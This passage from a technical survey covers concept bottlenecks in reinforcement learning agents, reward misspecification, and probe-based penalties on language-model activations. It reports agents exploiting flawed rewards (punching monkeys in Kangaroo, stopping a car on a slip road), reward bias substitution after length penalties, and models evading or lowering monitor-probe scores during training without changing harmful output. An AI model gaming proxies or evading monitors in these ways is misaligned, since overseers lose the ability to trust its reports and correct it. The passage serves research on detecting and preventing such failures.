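Masking an agent's estimates about itself shows how much that agent contributes. The team's reward fell sharply when both robots were productive, a little when only one was, and not at all when the masked robot was one that never moved. In *Capture the Flag*, masking suggested that one red agent was a defender, because it did worse without its estimates of itself, its own flag and one blue opponent. The other red agent did worse without its estimate of either flag or any agent, which suggested that it was an attacker. Recordings of the game confirmed both roles.

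When Grupen masked one teammate concept at a time in coordinating teams, only the teammate's orientation mattered to reward. This surprised him, so he checked whether the fixed value used for masking was an input the action head had never received. He replaced the orientation estimate with the estimator's average output for the direction each teammate usually faced, then rearranged that output to represent each of the other three directions. Reward fell with all four directions, familiar or not. When he trained new policies without orientation as a concept, "teammate has soup" mattered most.

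Grupen concludes that the teams rely on a single, brittle signal. That is plausible, but a mask removes everything the unit carries, including any leaked information. Orientation and "has soup" are both clues to how far the teammate has got with the recipe, and a jointly trained unit could carry more such clues. Even a familiar direction can be wrong in context, for instance if it makes a teammate at the delivery counter appear to face the tomatoes. Inserting the teammate's true orientation would better test what the unit means. If reward held up, the policy would be using the orientation itself. Grupen reports true-value replacement only for *Clean Up*.

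### Robots playing tag

The clearest case for replacing estimates comes from the robot game of tag in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues. Attackers try to reach a goal, and defenders try to tag them first, which requires being close and facing the right way. Only the defenders learn. The attackers approach along the left or right side, or move at random.

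The five concepts are whether an opponent is within tagging range, the attackers' strategy, which opponent to target, and the angle and distance to each opponent. One policy has all five and no residual channel. Another has only range, strategy and target, plus a residual channel. A third has no concepts. For each design, Zabounidis and colleagues trained two seeds in simulation and tested them in 100 simulated episodes. They also ran 20 episodes on small wheeled robots without further training. In half of the tests, a program replaced wrong estimates with the correct values at every step. The table shows the share of games the defenders won.

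| Game | Policy | Own estimates | True concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | Five concepts, no residual channel | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| | Three concepts, residual channel | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| | No concepts | 0.19 | – |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | Five concepts, no residual channel | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| | Three concepts, residual channel | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| | No concepts | 0.16 | – |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | Five concepts, no residual channel | 0.78 | 0.86 |
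| | Three concepts, residual channel | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| | No concepts | 0.31 | – |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | Five concepts, no residual channel | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| | Three concepts, residual channel | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| | No concepts | 0.35 | – |

The rise from 0.25 to 0.95, or from five wins in 20 games to nineteen, is the only statistically significant effect of using true concepts. The fall from 0.10 to 0.00, or from two wins to none, could easily be chance, but correcting the concepts still didn't help that policy.

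Without corrections, both concept policies did worse on the real robots than the policy without concepts, which had learned to drive in circles and tag constantly, whatever the opponents did. The table shows the concept errors behind this result. The first three rows give the share of wrong estimates, and the last two give the mean squared error.

| Concept | No residual channel, simulation | No residual channel, real | Residual channel, simulation | Residual channel, real |
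|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within range | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Strategy | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Target | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Angle (squared radians) | 0.10 | 3.48 | – | – |
| Distance (scale from −1 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.81 | – | – |

The typical error in the angle was about 18 degrees in simulation and about 107 degrees on the real robots. If opponents are equally likely to be in any direction, an estimator that always outputs "straight ahead" has a mean squared error of π²/3, or 3.29, which is slightly lower than the trained estimator's error on the real robots. The target estimate was wrong far more often than a coin toss would be.

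The concept estimates failed on the real robots even though the policy received every robot's position and heading from motion-capture cameras. The real robots accelerated, moved and responded to commands differently from the simulated ones, and a tagged robot had to drive off the field instead of vanishing as it did in simulation. The estimator had evidently learned to compute angles and distances in a way that worked only for the simulator's movements, so its accuracy in simulation did not reveal the problem.

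The action head did much better. When it received correct concepts, it won nearly every game, so what it had learned about responding to opponents still applied. Its win rate was even higher than in simulation, perhaps because the real attackers were slower to move and turn.

### Which concepts mattered

Zabounidis and colleagues also trained policies on fewer concepts, without a residual channel. In a separate experiment, they corrected only some of the full policy's concepts. The table gives win rates for both.

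| Concepts trained or corrected | Trained on these only, 2 against 2 | Trained on these only, 3 against 3 | Only these corrected, simulation | Only these corrected, real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Range, strategy, target | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| All except strategy | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Angle and distance | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

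Angle and distance mattered most. A policy trained on only these two concepts won almost as often as one trained on all five, and correcting only these two on the real robots raised the win rate from 0.25 to 0.80. Correcting the other three didn't help. When range and target were corrected as well, leaving only strategy uncorrected, the win rate was 0.60. The paper suggests that correcting range and target made the strategy estimate worse, but the difference is between 16 and 12 wins out of 20 and may be due to chance.

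The residual channel may not be to blame for the failure. The concept policy with that channel lacked angle and distance, so nobody could correct them, and correcting only the remaining three concepts didn't help the other concept policy either. However, a policy with range, strategy and target alone won only 23% of its simulated games, and adding the residual channel raised this to 51%. The channel must have carried some of the missing information, probably including where the opponents were, in units that nobody could read or correct. On the real robots, the policy with the residual channel estimated range and target well but still lost. Testing a policy with all five concepts and a residual channel would show how much harm the channel does by itself.

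False values also had the expected effects in simulation. When the experimenters fixed the strategy estimate at "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side. Setting "within range" to true made them try to tag much more often, and giving both defenders the same target lowered their win rate. These tests are better evidence about meaning than a change in reward, because the experimenters could predict what each value should do. They also show that a concept can steer behaviour without being very useful. The strategy estimate moved the whole team, but a policy trained without it won nearly as often.

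### When the side information changes

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They trained the models on clean images, added noise to the test images and then corrected the concepts. In a standard bottleneck model, correcting a concept sets it to a fixed value, such as 1 for "present". Once every concept is correct, the output part receives the same input for a noisy image as for a clean one, so its accuracy is the same for both.

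Models that represent concepts as vectors, or that have a residual channel, don't recover in this way. Their extra information still comes from the noisy image after every concept has been corrected, and the output part was never trained on information of that kind. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

Because the extra information is useful when the concept list is incomplete, they reduce it only when the model is unsure of its concepts. Each concept has a fixed vector v, to which the model adds a vector r(x) computed from the image:

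v + (1 − H(p))·r(x)

H(p) is the uncertainty of the concept estimate in bits. It is 1 when p is 0.5, which removes r(x), and 0 when the estimate is certain. The method works well on noisy images because noise tends to make the estimates less certain. In a test on animal photographs with only a tenth of the usual concepts, its accuracy on noisy images after corrections was up to about 48% higher than that of a concept embedding model. Its value for the tag robots would have depended on how certain their wrong estimates were, because the method keeps the extra information when the estimate confidently identifies the wrong opponent.

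### Interventions on other agents

Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE in four games by adding random errors to its concept estimates and then restoring the true values one concept at a time. They changed each discrete concept with a probability of 0.2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the continuous ones. Reward fell when they added the errors and rose as they removed them. This shows that the policies use the estimates, but it doesn't rule out that they also rely on leaked information, because removing artificial errors would help such a policy too. In *DoorKey*, changing only the estimate of whether the door was open changed the agent's next action.

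Raman and colleagues corrected a random share of the concepts in policies whose estimators made errors of their own. In *CartPole*, with concepts chosen by Decision-Relevant Selection, reward rose by 7% when half of the concepts were corrected and by 30% when three quarters were. This is consistent with the tag experiments, where partial corrections brought only part of the benefit. Corrections sometimes helped less with a variant that selects concepts based on the estimators' error rates, because the corrections changed those rates.

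Other tests show that a concept has an effect without showing what it means. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent for the board game Go that assigns each position to a numbered concept and chooses its move accordingly. The experimenters replaced the concept with five alternatives in turn in each of 500 positions, and the move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. The concept therefore influences the move, but nobody had predicted which move each concept should lead to.

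They then had the agent play random legal moves whenever a particular concept was active. This lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points for concept 47, which was active in 33% of positions, and by 48.2 points for concept 16, which was active in only 15.4%. How often a concept is active is therefore a poor guide to how much the win rate depends on it. But this test doesn't isolate the concept's effect, because random moves would do more damage in critical positions even if the agent had no concepts.

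Balloch gives a more meaningful example from a world model. In a scene that contained moka pots but no pans, he set the moka pot concept to "absent" and the pan concept to "present". In the predicted image, the pots faded and a pan appeared. The change matches the names of the concepts, but it is a single example and concerns the model's prediction, not the robot's actions.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a control that would also suit agents. The experimenters strengthened the concepts present in each image, then repeated the test with the links between labels and concept units shuffled, keeping the number of strengthened concepts per image the same. The improvement depended on strengthening the right units. A comparable test for the kitchen robot would insert true concept values from a different moment of the game. If these worked as well as the current values, the robot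 would not be using concept values as information about the kitchen.

### What replacement tests can miss

Like tests of accuracy, replacement tests can't reveal a wrong label if the replacement comes from the same source as the label. They can also miss a concept that the policy uses when another estimate carries the same information. If the robot can tell that the pot is full from either "cooking" or "full", masking them one at a time may have no effect, while masking both would make it cook badly. Testing every combination is impractical, because even 13 concepts have 8,191 combinations.

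The result also holds only for the situations tested. In simulation, replacing the tag policy's concept estimates with true values barely changed its win rate, and replacing them with false values changed its behaviour as expected. Those results alone gave little reason to expect that the policy would lose three quarters of its games on real robots.

Finally, an intervention bypasses the estimator, so it shows what the action head does with "pot full" but not what causes the estimator to output that value. A robot that infers a full pot from its partner turning away would still fetch a dish whenever somebody set the estimate to "full". The experimenter would have to change the kitchen to discover the shortcut, for instance by making the partner turn away from a pot with only two tomatoes in it.

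## Why accurate concepts do not correct a wrong reward

A concept penalty falls to zero when every concept estimate is correct, regardless of how the agent uses the estimates. How it uses them depends on the proxy reward. The clearest evidence for this comes from agents that don't need to learn their concepts because a program computes them almost without error.

### Exact concepts in Atari games

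In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built such agents for nine Atari games. They call them successive concept bottleneck agents (SCoBots) because each game frame passes through several layers of concepts.

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as class, size, colour, and current and previous position.
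2. A set of fixed functions computes relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses an action from the relations. It is a small neural network trained with PPO, which an algorithm afterwards converts into a decision tree so that a person can follow the comparisons behind each action.

In the main experiments, the extractor read the objects from the game's memory. Reward couldn't distort the concepts because neither the extractor nor the relation functions learned from reward. A person can guide a SCoBot by removing concepts from the list, which Delfosse and colleagues call pruning, or by adding a reward computed from the concepts.

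The table compares average game scores after 20 million frames of training, with three runs per agent. The deep agent uses the same training algorithm but works directly from pixels.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Deep agent | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| *Kangaroo* | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| *Skiing* | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
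| *Boxing* | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |

### The shortcut in *Pong*

In *Pong*, the agent moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the opponent's paddle. The three agents in the table play it about equally well. But Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot and found that it based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

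This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between their heights was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable signal.

The reward for scoring a point in *Pong* matched what the designers want, but following the ball and following the opponent earned the same reward throughout training. A concept penalty could not have favoured one over the other, because the agent's concepts already included accurate positions for both objects.

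To confirm the shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The unguided SCoBots and the deep agents both fell to the level of random play. Maps of the pixels that mattered to the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which misleadingly suggested that they were tracking the ball. Hiding an object is a harsh test, though, because the agent never saw such input in training. A gentler version, "lazy enemy", leaves the opponent visible and freezes it only while the ball is travelling towards the agent.

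Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six kinds of deep agent on this version. Five agents' scores fell from between 5 and 20 to between −13 and −18. The score of the sixth, IMPALA, which has a more complex network, fell only from 9 to 6, so training on pixels and reward doesn't always produce the shortcut.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the SCoBot by removing the opponent from its object list and retraining it. The new agent could play with the opponent hidden. It scored 17.5 on the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before. This difference is well within the noise, so nobody could have detected the fault or the repair from the ordinary score. A deep agent has no object list to edit. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent.

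Pruning requires someone to judge which concepts the agent doesn't need, and that judgement can be wrong. In *Boxing*, the guided SCoBot scored 69.0 and the unguided one 97.1, perhaps because the pruned list left out the boxers' previous positions and speeds.

Good object concepts don't rule out other shortcuts either. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, most meant to be no harder than the original. SCoBots lost the least overall, about 20% of their score, but still did much worse on some variations that changed the gameplay. Human players were tested on 15 of the variations and improved on 13.

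### A wrong ranking in *Kangaroo*

In *Kangaroo*, the reward itself is wrong. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and free her joey, but she also gets points for punching monkeys. According to Delfosse and colleagues, an agent can earn more in total by staying on the bottom floor and punching than by climbing. Their unguided SCoBots did this. They had accurate positions for the monkeys and the joey, and used them to fight the monkeys.

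The correction was an extra reward based on the kangaroo's movement. If Δx is the distance she moves along a floor in the direction of the route, and Δy the distance she climbs, the extra reward is

Δx + Δy/5

With this reward, the guided SCoBots completed the level in every test, while neither the unguided SCoBots nor the deep agents did. Their list of concepts was also shorter, but the change in their aim most likely came from the reward.

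The guided agent also earned more of the game's own points than the unguided one, 4,050 against 2,777, so the unguided agent had not yet maximised its own reward. The extra reward may have helped partly by leading the agent to discover climbing. But the deep PPO agents that Blüml and colleagues tested scored about 13,500 after 200 million frames, more than three times as much as the guided SCoBot, so in the long run the game does seem to give more points for something other than the rescue.

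Blüml and colleagues also tested a version in which the monkeys and their coconuts are harmless, making the way to the joey safe. The six kinds of deep agent had scored between 6,200 and 14,300 in the ordinary game, but scored 81 or less in this version, although fruit and the joey were still worth points. Human players scored higher than before. The change may have confused the agents, but the result is what we would expect if they had learned only to fight.

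### Better estimates under a wrong ranking

In a simplified version of *Kangaroo*, an agent with a wrong reward serves its designers less well as its concepts become more accurate. The kangaroo stands between a ladder leading to the joey and a group of monkeys, and estimates which side the monkeys are on. The estimate is right with probability p. Reaching the joey is worth 1 to the designers and punching monkeys is worth 0, but the game gives more reward for punching. An agent that maximises the game's reward walks to the side where it expects monkeys, so it reaches the ladder and climbs to the joey only when its estimate is wrong. Its average value to the designers is therefore 1 − p, which falls from 0.5 when the estimate is no better than chance to 0 when it is perfect.

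In general, let outcome a be better than b by the true objective r*, and let the proxy r̃ rank b above a. An agent that gets the outcome it is aiming for with probability p has the expected true reward

r*(a) − p[r*(a) − r*(b)]

The bracket is positive, so the expression falls as p rises. Perfect estimates let the agent reach the worse outcome more reliably.

Most proxies rank some choices correctly. Suppose the proxy misranks a share w of the choices an agent meets, that getting the proxy's favourite costs H in those cases, and that it gains G in the others. Each increase in p then changes the true reward in proportion to

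(1 − w)G − wH

If the proxy reward misranks one choice in ten, better estimates still help overall unless the loss from a misranked choice is more than nine times the gain from a correctly ranked one. Accurate concepts therefore help under many imperfect rewards, but they can do harm where the rare mistakes are severe.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an experiment related to this argument. An agent sets social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. The proxy reward counts infections and the severity of the rules, and the true reward also counts political cost. When the simulation tested more people, which gave the agent a more accurate picture of the epidemic, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. Because the proxy reward didn't rise, it isn't clear that the agent was using the better information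 to pursue the proxy.

In a traffic task, the agent controls a car joining a motorway and receives the exact positions and speeds of that car and its neighbours. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge. Larger ones learned to stop the car permanently on the slip road, which keeps the many cars on the motorway moving fast. The larger, more capable networks did worse on the true objective even though they had the same accurate inputs. In one of the Atari tasks, by contrast, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward, as the formula allows when the rankings mostly agree.

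For language models, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved an exact version. Training usually maximises a proxy reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. At the optimum, the change in true reward is

Cov( r*, e^(r̃/β) / E[e^(r̃/β)] )

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's responses to a prompt. The second term is the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability. True reward falls when training mostly promotes responses with a low r*. The formula has no term for the model's internal representation, so once the best policy for the proxy is fixed, more accurate concepts inside the model can't improve its result.

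A proxy can look excellent before training and still have this effect. In an invented example, half of the starting model's responses are poor, 49% are good, and 1% exploit a flaw in the reward. The proxy gives them 0, 1 and 2 points, while their true values are 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.92. The formula gives these averages:

| β | True reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 |
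| 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 |

Moderate optimisation pressure helps, but strong pressure turns nearly every response into an exploit, as Goodhart's law predicts. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same problem by splitting the reward into true and spurious parts, and shows that the spurious part can dominate as training becomes more aggressive.

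### Rewards built from concepts

One could try to correct a wrong reward by building it from concepts too. Delfosse and colleagues did this in *Skiing*, where the player has to pass between pairs of flags. The game takes off points as time passes but gives the large reward for the flags only at the end, and both the unguided SCoBots and the deep agents did worse than random play. The first extra reward depended on the horizontal distances to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. After Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for speed, the agent scored −6,530, much closer to the human score. The distances were exact both times, but the first reward didn't encourage the agent to keep moving, which the designers had taken for granted.

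Designers of language models can rarely write a reward by hand in this way. They usually train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people prefer, and use its output as the reward. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, put a concept bottleneck into this network. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

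r(x, y) = Σ w_k(x) c_k(x, y)

where the c_k are estimates of ten attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The weights w_k depend on the prompt, so that safety, for instance, can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. The larger the difference between the rewards of two responses, the more confidently the model predicts that people will prefer the higher one. Training counts the errors in the attributes and in the preferences equally.

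Labels for ten attributes on every pair of responses are expensive, so the method buys them a few at a time. For each possible label it calculates the expected information gain,

H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

where H is uncertainty in bits and the averages run over plausible versions of the model. Suppose one version gives a probability of 0.9 that response A is the more truthful, and another gives 0.1. The average is 0.5, with an uncertainty of 1 bit, but each version alone has an uncertainty of only 0.47, so the label is worth 0.53 bits. If both versions answer 0.5, the gain is zero, because the versions don't disagree about anything that the label could settle.

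Laguna and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, using attribute labels from GPT-4o. Over five random seeds, the attribute estimates became accurate faster than when labels were chosen at random. Choosing the labels with the highest predicted variance made little difference. The predicted preferences were about equally accurate however the labels were chosen.

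These results show that the method needs fewer labels. They are weaker evidence that ten attributes capture what people want, because Laguna and colleagues computed the preference labels as a weighted sum of the same attributes. The researchers also report no experiment in which a policy was trained against the reward model, so it is unknown whether the model would stay accurate under optimisation pressure. The model's advantage is that a designer can read its weights and, for example, spot and remove a large positive weight on verbosity before training a policy.

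### Correcting one attribute at a time

Many reward models favour long responses, so developers often subtract a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after such a correction. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against an existing reward model, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They did four runs of 600 steps for each penalty. The training algorithm generates four responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

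They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes a short answer and states its confidence.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
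| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended. At the highest setting, the model also became less accurate on TriviaQA, more confident, and worse at signalling which of its answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects. There was no clear change in how often the model gave in when a user objected.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias moves optimisation pressure to another that is correlated with it. They point out that reward models tend to favour confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging. That explanation is plausible, but confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. The experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty did harm elsewhere than that the pressure moved to confidence. They didn't measure whether confidence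 influenced the reward more after the correction. They also tested only one language model and one reward model.

A simple case in their theory makes the mechanism clearer. Suppose the reward adds up length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters. Let Σ₁₂ be the covariance of length with confidence among the starting model's responses, and Σ₁₃ the covariance of length with quality. With the drift penalty β from before, removing length from the reward changes the trained model's averages by

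confidence: −Σ₁₂/β  quality: −Σ₁₃/β

If long responses tend to hedge, Σ₁₂ is negative and confidence rises, because the correction removes the reward for length, which had favoured responses that hedge. The reward for confidence hasn't changed. If longer responses also tend to be better, quality falls.

Both covariances belong to the model that is about to be trained, so a fixed collection of test responses may not reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a correction with identical results on such a collection can succeed with one starting model and do harm with another. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every response in the collection. Testers need to train against the corrected reward, or at least select responses with it, and then measure both the true reward and the attributes that nobody meant to change. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections,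 and none came with all of this evidence.

They also tested two published corrections for length on five reward models. The first cut the average correlation between length and reward across a set of responses from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares responses to the same prompt, and among those, the four newer models now tended to give shorter responses higher rewards. For three of these models, length affected the reward more than it had before the correction. The second correction reduced the dependence on length for all five models and improved the chosen responses for four of them. Correcting one attribute can work, although the test didn't track the other attributes.

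### When only some concepts carry a penalty

A concept penalty differs from a length penalty because it acts on the agent's estimates and leaves the reward alone. (The two come closer when designers subtract a probe's score from the reward.) Something similar could still happen if the designer penalises some concepts more strongly than others. Suppose the estimates for a door and a pot can both carry information about a key that isn't on the concept list. Let d₁ and d₂ be their distortions, with penalties λ₁d₁² and λ₂d₂², and let the task gain be

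g(d₁ + d₂) − (d₁ + d₂)²/2

so that further distortion helps less and less. Training settles where

2λ₁d₁ = 2λ₂d₂ = g − (d₁ + d₂)

With g = 0.3 and both weights at 0.5, each distortion is 0.1. If the designer raises λ₁ to 5, the distortion of the door estimate falls to 0.014 and that of the pot estimate rises to 0.143. Total distortion falls from 0.2 to 0.157, because only part of the distortion removed from the door estimate moves to the pot estimate. If the two estimates carried unrelated information, with separate gains, a stronger penalty on the door estimate would not change the distortion of the pot estimate.

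Grupen's sweep doesn't test this, because it changed the weight for all concepts together. The closest evidence comes from Parisini and colleagues, whose image classifiers usually leaked more through the remaining concepts when a needed concept was missing from the list. A direct test would raise the penalty on one concept and measure error and leakage in all the others, in the situations the trained agent reaches. Even that test would cover only the concepts somebody thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues accept the same limit for corrections to several attributes at once.

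## Concept penalties on the activations of language models

Researchers label a set of examples once, fit a probe to them, and use the probe to score what a language model writes during training. They do this because no simulator supplies the true concepts at every step, and no program can look up whether a paragraph is harmful or a claim about a court case is true.

The penalty usually has a different aim too. Grupen's penalty pulls an estimate towards its label, whether the estimate is too high or too low. A penalty on a probe's score for an unwanted concept, such as harmfulness, has no label to compare the score with, so it falls whenever the score falls. This can happen because the model has stopped writing harmful text or because the probe has stopped detecting it.

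### Fitting a probe

For each token of text, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, on the way to predicting the next token. A linear probe multiplies the activations z by weights w and turns the result into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a typical procedure:

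1. Collect responses with labels for the concept, and divide them into a training set, a development set and a test set.
2. Run the language model over the responses and store the activations from several layers. The model's own weights stay frozen.
3. Subtract each activation's mean and divide by its standard deviation, taking both from the training set.
4. Adjust w and b to minimise the log loss on the training set, separately for each layer.
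5. Keep the layer whose probe does best on the development set, and measure its accuracy on the test set.

Labelling the data for a probe can be cheap. In that paper's reinforcement learning experiments, the probe that supplied the rewards was trained on 450 responses, with 50 more used to choose the layer. The 3,766 labels, each for one criterion of a marking scheme, cost about $2.43. The reward was the probability the probe gave, so a response could get partial credit.

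The usual test metric is the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. If the training program needs a yes-or-no answer, the designer also picks a threshold, often the score that 5% of unproblematic responses exceed.

A response has many tokens, so the probe also has to combine their activations. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that probes that averaged over all tokens, or read only the last one, were very sensitive to response length. The model easily evaded these probes as its responses grew longer during training. The team switched to a probe that learns which tokens to weight most.

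### Expressing a concept and relying on it

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, put such penalties into a common form. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Training minimises

L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, R is the task risk (the average loss on the task) and ω measures how badly the model violates a rule about a concept. This has the same shape as Grupen's objective, and it has the same weakness, since a finite λ need not enforce the rule exactly.

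Fel and colleagues distinguish rules about expression, which limit how much of a concept appears in the model's output or activations, from rules about reliance, which limit how much a decision depends on the concept. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender but should not use it to score the applicant. The distinction also matters for safety training. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so a penalty that removed the concept of harm from its activations could make it worse at refusing.

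For expression, ω is the average probe score of the model's responses. For reliance, an outside judge is little help, because it can see that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the score depends on it. Fel and colleagues instead measure how much the score s changes when the concept changes, and penalise the square of that change. One version takes the activations for one applicant, replaces the part that encodes gender with another applicant's, and compares the scores. This amounts to a concept intervention that serves as a training signal. Another version uses the slope of the score along v, the direction in which the activations change with the concept:

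ω = E[ (∇s·v)² ]

If the score is a weighted sum w·z + b of the activations, the penalty is zero only when w·v = 0.

The rule depends on choosing the right direction v, and the weights of an accurate probe can point the wrong way. Suppose the activations are two numbers, z₁ = c + n and z₂ = n, where c is the concept and n is unrelated variation. A good probe computes z₁ − z₂, which equals c. Using its weights as the direction gives v = (1, −1), and the penalty is then zero whenever the model gives both numbers the same weight. The model could therefore output z₁ + z₂ = c + 2n, which still depends on c. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept is (1, 0), which is the direction in which the concept moves them. A penalty along that direction removes the dependence. Fel and colleagues recommend this difference of means for the penalty on reliance. They report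 that both kinds of penalty greatly reduced the targeted behaviour in their experiments, which included language models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response y to a prompt, and q(y) the probe's score for it. The expression penalty is the sum of π(y)q(y) over all responses. When the probe reads the model's own activations, both factors depend on the weights, so the gradient has two terms:

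∇ω = E[ q(y) ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇q(y) ]

The first term makes the model less likely to sample responses with high scores. The second keeps the response fixed and changes its activations to lower the score.

Suppose 40% of a model's responses are harmful and score 0.9, while the rest are harmless and score 0.1. The average score is 0.42. If training cuts the harmful share to 30%, the average falls to 0.34. The average also falls to 0.34 if the harmful share stays at 40% but the activations behind those responses shift enough to lower their score to 0.7. The penalty is the same in both cases, although only the first change reduces the number of harmful responses.

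A designer can remove the second term by detaching the score, so that the training program treats q as a fixed number, as it would any reward. Grupen did the reverse, putting concept error in the loss but not in the reward. His labels made this safer because they defined the right estimate for each observation.

Even when the score is detached, each update that changes the text also changes the activations the probe reads, because the same weights produce both. If the probe instead reads a frozen copy of the original model, the score of a given text stays fixed, and the model can lower the penalty only by writing different text. That text could still be harmful if the probe on the frozen copy misses it.

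### Probes as rewards for correcting false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, used a frozen copy to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, against hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. They rewarded a wanted concept, a successful correction, so the training raised the probe's score instead of lowering it.

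The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model. Gemma wrote four long answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini extracted about 65 checkable claims per answer, nearly 5 million in all, and checked each one twice with a web search. It found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided. Gemma then received each unsupported claim and maintained, corrected or retracted it. Gemini judged that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, but that 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

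Prasad and colleagues fitted four probes to these labels, all on the original Gemma's activations. One marks the words that make up a claim, and another estimates whether the claim is false, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction has succeeded.

1. The model in training answers a batch of questions.
2. The frozen copy reads the answers, and the first two probes flag claims that are false with a probability of at least 0.7.
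3. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 short follow-ups, each of which maintains, corrects or retracts the claim.
4. The frozen copy, prompted as a judge, checks whether each follow-up is readable and specific.
5. The frozen copy reads the follow-ups that pass, and the correction or retraction probe scores them.
6. The training algorithm makes follow-ups with above-average rewards more probable.

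An unreadable follow-up earns −0.2, and one that is vague or maintains the claim earns 0. A correction earns its probe score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier to learn, so the program subtracts a surcharge m from their score and multiplies the result by 0.65. After each round it updates the surcharge,

m ← m + 0.2(f − 0.4)

where f is the share of retractions among the valid corrections and retractions. If the model retracts too often, m rises until corrections pay better.

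After 360 steps, Prasad and colleagues tested the model on 999 new questions. At test time, the model wrote 32 follow-ups for each flagged claim, and the probes helped choose the best. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5 |
| After training, answers without follow-ups | 15.8 |
| After training, with follow-ups inserted into the answer | 9.6 |
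| The same, minus the net number of claims that the follow-ups repaired | 7.4 |

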